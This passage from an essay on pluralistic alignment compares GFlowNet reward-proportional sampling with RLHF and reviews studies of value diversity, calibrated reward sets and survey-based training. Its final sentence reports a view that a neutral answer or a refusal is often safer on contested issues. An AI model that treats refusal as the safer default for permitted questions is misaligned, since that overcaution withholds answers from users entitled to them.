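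Bartoldson and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, since they kept the RLHF target and changed the training. In their method, several processors generate texts and add them to a shared store, while another trains the model on them. The task was to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model trained on people's comparisons. With Pythia 410M, a very small open model, their method and PPO both had a win rate of 0.86, measured with a larger reward model, and online DPO had 0.85. All the trained models stayed about equally close to the reference model.

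The theory predicts that near-tie, since the methods have the same target. GFlowNet training was about five times as fast as the quickest DPO alternative. Bartoldson and colleagues report no measure of diversity for this task, so the result can't show whether GFlowNet training preserved answers that PPO lost.

It also suggests a limit on learning from older texts. When at least half of the training questions used the most recent texts, win rates were 0.80 or higher. When the share fell to 40%, the win rate dropped to 0.67.

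### Tests on reasoning

The larger GFlowNet experiments use mathematics and coding problems, where a program can check the answer. In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models of 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics and a 7-billion-parameter model on code. They report average gains of 10.0% over GRPO and 5.1% over PPO on mathematics, smaller but consistent gains on code, and more varied ways of reaching the answers.

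Zhu and colleagues' target has the same form as RLHF's, including the reference model, although they describe their method as matching the reward distribution instead of maximizing reward. They multiply the reward by 15, which corresponds to a β of about 0.07. They also divide the log-probabilities by the length of the response to keep training stable, which makes the target sharper still. If all responses are n tokens long, the loss reaches zero when the policy matches a target that multiplies the reward by 15n. Such a target can still include many different correct solutions, because they all earn the same reward, but it would give almost no probability to a 40% minority's answer if that answer scored slightly lower.

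FlowRL uses a small extra network to estimate Z, the normalizer, for each question. In *GFlowRL* (July 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues traced much of FlowRL's instability to this network. It starts from random values and has only a few hundred updates to learn a difficult quantity, while the language model is already well trained. When they replaced the network's output with random noise, average accuracy was 36.19%, compared with 35.61% for the learned version. In FlowRL's training logs, gradients exceeded one million on 55 of 421 steps.

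GFlowRL instead estimates the normalizer by averaging over the group of answers the model has just written to the same question, much as GRPO uses the group's average reward as a baseline. With that change and two safeguards against extreme updates, training was stable on models with up to 235 billion parameters. A 14-billion-parameter version reached a rating of 2048 on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, 144 points above FlowRL at the same size.

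GFlowNet training therefore works at a much larger scale than the small models of 2023, though neither FlowRL nor GFlowRL was tested on people's preferences. Liu and colleagues prove that, without the division by length, a model with zero loss would have the RLHF distribution. They add that the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach that distribution. Critics find the same gap between optimum and practice in RLHF.

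## Whether diverse outputs represent plural values

Since a GFlowNet and RLHF can share a target, it matters more whether that target contains the views people hold. A model could vary its wording and examples across a thousand replies and still give everyone the same advice. The argument works only if the answers that disappear in training include views people hold, and sampling brings those views back in roughly the right shares.

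### What happens to values in training

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers to survey questions with those of people in the United States and Japan, before and after fine-tuning. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two groups choose each answer in the same proportions and grows as the proportions diverge. Fine-tuning increased the distance from the American answers from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B and from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B. For GPT-3, it rose only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.42. The distance between the Japanese and American answers was 0.26, smaller than that between any of these models and the Americans, even before fine-tuning.

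These models are now old, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned only on example answers, also moved away from the American answers, though the distance rose only from 0.38 to 0.41.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, as part of their work on the Community Alignment dataset. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as for travel recommendations, and picked the best of four responses. One was a model's default response, two took opposite sides on a question of values, and one was balanced. Most of the requests tested two divides from the World Values Survey, traditional against secular values and survival against self-expression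 values. Survival values put economic and physical security first. For example, one response to someone struggling with a loss might mention faith, and another only time and healing.

In every country, people's preferences centered on the balanced position but varied widely. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expressive sides, which matched only 41% of people's preferences. In sets of four responses drawn independently from a model, one expressing traditional values turned up 15% of the time on average, and one expressing survival values 30%. Raising the temperature, which makes wording more random, did not reliably make the values more varied.

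The study shows a gap between people and finished models, but it doesn't show how much of that gap RLHF caused. The gap was smaller in French, Italian and Portuguese.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, view the lost variety more favorably. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, such as who the greatest woman in history is. On the controversial questions, vocabulary overlap between a model's replies to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the chat model, but the chat model's replies were about eleven times as long. The base model mostly answered either yes or no, while the chat model gave both sides much more often. Content that appeared only in the base model's replies was usually unhelpful.

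Much of the content that seemed lost had moved into longer answers, so distributional pluralism fell while Overton pluralism rose. Lake and colleagues found no sign that fine-tuning suppressed particular viewpoints, but they tested only small models, in English, and their method could not detect views that the base model already lacked.

Both studies can be right, because a model may well be even-handed about open controversies and one-sided in everyday advice. A controversial yes-or-no question prompts a model to set out both sides. A grieving person wants comfort rather than a survey of beliefs, and values enter the reply through its assumptions.

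The loss of variety that researchers find also depends on what they measure. According to *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), in most of the models tested, the variety of arguments for a given value fell only slightly or stayed about the same after alignment. But a model could keep many arguments for one value while dropping other values. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), the variety of meaningfully different answers held steady or rose during preference training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. That model had already been aligned once, so the results would not show any earlier loss.

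### One score for everyone

Sampling in proportion to reward can preserve only the information that is in the reward. One score per answer is enough in the 60/40 example, which has only two answers. With more answers, a minority's favorite can score low because everyone else dislikes it. The example below is a deduction from the Bradley-Terry formula, not a criticism taken from the literature.

Suppose a question has six answers. Five are equally popular, and 10% of people rank the sixth first while everyone else ranks it last. The sixth wins 10% of its comparisons with any other answer, so its weight, exp(score), is one-ninth of each of theirs. A proportional sampler gives it a share of

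(1/9) / (5 + 1/9)

or about 2%, although it is the first choice of 10%. RLHF does far worse: with β = 0.1 and an even reference model, the sixth answer would appear about once in 17 billion replies. So this is no reason to prefer RLHF, but it does mean that proportional sampling can badly under-represent a minority.

Real reward models add biases of their own. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turned the scores of seven open reward models into shares using exp(score), as a proportional sampler would, and compared them with people's answers. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, agreement with one dataset's respondents as a whole ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, depending on the reward model. All seven agreed most with much the same groups, and were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting the reward models to reflect a particular group did not remove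 the bias. A sampler that followed these scores perfectly would reproduce that bias.

Some views may never reach the reward model. If all four responses in front of a rater are secular, the rater's choice can't reveal a preference for a traditional one. Zhang and colleagues partly remedied this simply by asking one model for four responses that represent diverse values, which raised the coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%. They then fine-tuned models towards each value in turn. Models trained on the more varied responses beat the original model roughly 70% to 90% of the time, while those trained on ordinary responses beat it about as often as chance.

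### Keeping the rewards apart

A developer can also avoid combining everyone's preferences into one score. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small set of reward models and give each a weight. The set is "pairwise calibrated" if, for any two responses, the reward models that score the first one higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of raters prefer A to B, models with 60% of the weight should score A higher than B. The method needs several raters for each comparison but no information about who they are. It adds one reward model at a time, training each to correct the error left by the earlier ones.

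Halpern and colleagues prove that the set of reward models can be small. Its size need only be proportional to 1/ε for an average squared error of ε. They tested sets of up to eight models, built on Llama 3 8B, on four datasets. Sets of two to four models were better calibrated than a single reward model that always sides with the majority could be.

That is a weaker baseline than proportional sampling, which doesn't treat a score as a majority vote and can already reproduce a 60/40 split between two answers. The results therefore don't show that using several rewards is better than sampling in proportion to one. Halpern and colleagues also used each reward model only to rank existing responses, not to train a language model.

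Calibration on pairs doesn't settle the six-answer example either. A set of reward models would be calibrated if models with 10% of the weight put the sixth answer first. The set would also be calibrated if no model put that answer first, but five models, each with 10% of the weight, ranked it just above a different rival. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that pairwise data can't determine how many people would choose each answer from a larger set. To learn this, developers would have to ask people to rank several answers or pick the best of them.

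Jain's own work suggests another approach, the adjustable trade-off of *Multi-Objective GFlowNets*. With two objectives, the simplest form of the reward for an object x is

w · R₁(x) + (1 − w) · R₂(x)

where w is between 0 and 1. Jain and co-authors sharpen this by raising it to a power, and train one network to sample in proportion to the result for any w. In a test that built molecules from fragments, it earned higher rewards than the reinforcement learning methods and had a diversity score of 0.75, against 0.48 for the best of them. On DNA sequences, one reinforcement learning method found better trade-offs, but mostly by repeating the pattern GCGCGC. The GFlowNet's sequences were much more varied.

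These were all design tasks or artificial test problems, and none involved human values. But a developer could replace the chemical objectives with reward models for different groups of people. Setting w to 1 would produce answers for the first group, a form of steerable pluralism. Setting w to 1 for a random 60% of replies and to 0 for the rest would produce distributional pluralism. *GFlowNet Foundations* describes a similar procedure that covers different trade-offs by drawing the weights first and then the object. Applying it to human values is an extrapolation, not something Jain proposed.

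Weighting reward models for different groups would require someone to decide which groups get one. Sorensen and colleagues also note that many philosophers believe some values can't be traded off against each other. If they are right, no set of weights makes sense for those values.

Weighted sums can also miss compromises, as *Order-Preserving GFlowNets* (2023) points out. Suppose answer A scores 1 with one group and 0 with the other, B does the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.4 with both. No weighting of the two groups makes the compromise the top answer. A sampler that chooses answers in proportion to their weighted scores would still pick it 29% of the time. But with equal weights and the reward raised to the 16th power, the lowest exponent in one of Jain and co-authors' analyses, its share would fall to 1.4%.

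### More wordings, more weight

A proportional sampler assigns probability to individual texts rather than to the views they express, so B's three wordings outweighed A's one in the earlier example. This objection is also deduced from how the method works.

The same molecule can be built in many orders, and GFlowNets can correct for this because a program can check that two orders lead to the same molecule. But "No" and "I wouldn't" are different strings, and nothing in the GFlowNet's training marks them as the same view.

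The remedy is to set each perspective's share directly. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) let a developer specify how often each perspective should appear. Their method then maximizes the usual RLHF objective while keeping the model close to those shares. In theory, this changes each perspective's total share but leaves the proportions among the responses within it the same as under RLHF. If perspectives A and B have shares of exactly 60% and 40%, B's phrasings get 40% in total, however many there are.

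In the practical version, a language model judges which perspective each response expresses, and a PPO-style algorithm does the training. In experiments, this method improved the trained model's reward on one value divide while moving its mix of responses on another closer to the chosen shares. The outcome depends on how the judge sorts responses. For example, counting "no" and "only for extra jobs" as one view or as two would change the trained model's answers about paying children for chores.

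Sampling a group before generating the text, as in the extension of *Multi-Objective GFlowNets*, would also help. B's phrasings would then take probability mainly from one another, if each group's reward model gave little weight to the other group's answer.

A third option is to do without a reward and train on survey results. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (October 2026), Nelson Jo used about 1,500 questions from American opinion surveys. Jo trained Llama-3.2 1B, a very small model, to give each answer letter a probability closer to the percentage of people who chose it. The average distance from the survey results, on a different measure from Sorensen and colleagues', was 0.22 for the original model and 0.13 for the trained model on new questions. Adjusting the original model's temperature, with one setting for all questions, only reduced the distance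 to 0.17. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) describes earlier work, from 2025, that trained models on surveys from many countries.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording, since each view is represented by a single letter. Jo also trained the model on free-form answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and grouped similar answers to measure the result. The gain was smaller than on multiple-choice questions. The average distance from people's answers on new questions fell by 0.07, to 0.67, on a scale where 1 means no overlap.

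Both kinds of training had side effects. The model trained on surveys did worse on a general-knowledge test. The one trained on the game show did better on that test, but it cut off about a third of its short stories early and told jokes without punchlines.

### One reply, one view

Someone who asks a question once gets one sample from the distribution, and one sample provides neither Overton nor steerable pluralism. This objection applies to any method of achieving distributional pluralism, and Sorensen and colleagues accept that distributional pluralism may conflict with Overton pluralism.

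A developer can draw several answers from a model and combine them before the user sees anything. If the model gives one view 60% of the time and another 40%, five draws will include both about 91% of the time. With a 98/2 split, they will include both only about 10% of the time. A wide distribution therefore makes it easier to produce an Overton answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest combining the outputs of their separate models in this way.

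But there are simpler ways to get such an answer. A single prompt can ask for several views, as in the study by Zhang and colleagues, and the chat model that Lake and colleagues tested often gave both sides without such a prompt. Models can also describe a split in opinion that their own answers don't show. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) gives evidence that the percentages a model states for each survey option are closer to people's answers than the model's probabilities, which concentrate on one or two options. A chatbot could tell a parent that people disagree about paying for chores without drawing its answers from that range of opinion.

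A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer from a given perspective on request. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of value divides such as individualism against collectivism. As training went on, the models became worse at answering from the other side when told to. In most of the failures, they also could not identify which answer belonged to that side. A weaker KL penalty made the decline worse.

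Extra training on identifying the right answer restored much of this ability but left the models' default views mostly one-sided. So a model can be steerable without having a wide range of default views. However, the training data was deliberately one-sided, and the loss may be smaller in commercial models, whose training mixes many aims.

### Whose shares, and which answers

Matching a population's views exactly could still be the wrong goal. A GFlowNet's reward is always positive, so any answer can appear, including ones that few people would defend. If 1% of a population endorses a cruel answer, a model that matches the population will give that answer about 10,000 times in a million replies. Sorensen and colleagues raise this concern about distributional pluralism in general, and suggest restricting the model to a range of reasonable answers. A GFlowNet developer could do this by setting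 the reward very close to zero outside that range. Unacceptable texts are so numerous that even small probabilities for each would otherwise add up.

Halpern and colleagues offer another safeguard. They prove that a developer can remove reward models that disagree unusually often with the population while worsening calibration by only a limited amount. But their test measures only disagreement, so it can't distinguish a cruel view from a decent but unpopular one.

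Someone still has to decide which views are reasonable. Kasirzadeh (2024) makes a general criticism of pluralistic alignment in a short talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment*, which doesn't mention Jain or GFlowNets. Developers have to choose what counts as a value, which population to ask, how to measure its views and how to resolve conflicts between them, and they rely on some idea of what makes those choices legitimate. Kasirzadeh reviewed a range of projects and found that many gave little justification for their choices and had no basis in theories of pluralism. She warns that this could lead to "pluralistic washings".

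The criticism applies to reward-proportional sampling, which provides a rule for combining views but doesn't establish whose views count or why each should get a proportional share. Even a model that closely matches the chosen population overall can misrepresent groups within it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives the example of two equally large groups, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer an option. A model that reversed the two groups' views would still match the overall 50/50 split.

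A defender can answer that every method involves these choices. RLHF also depends on a particular set of raters and a rule for combining their judgments, but the rule is hard to see in a single score. A developer who publishes a 60/40 target and the survey behind it gives critics something definite to dispute. This is a good reason to make the target explicit, but it doesn't justify any particular target. Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population on highly contested or sensitive issues.
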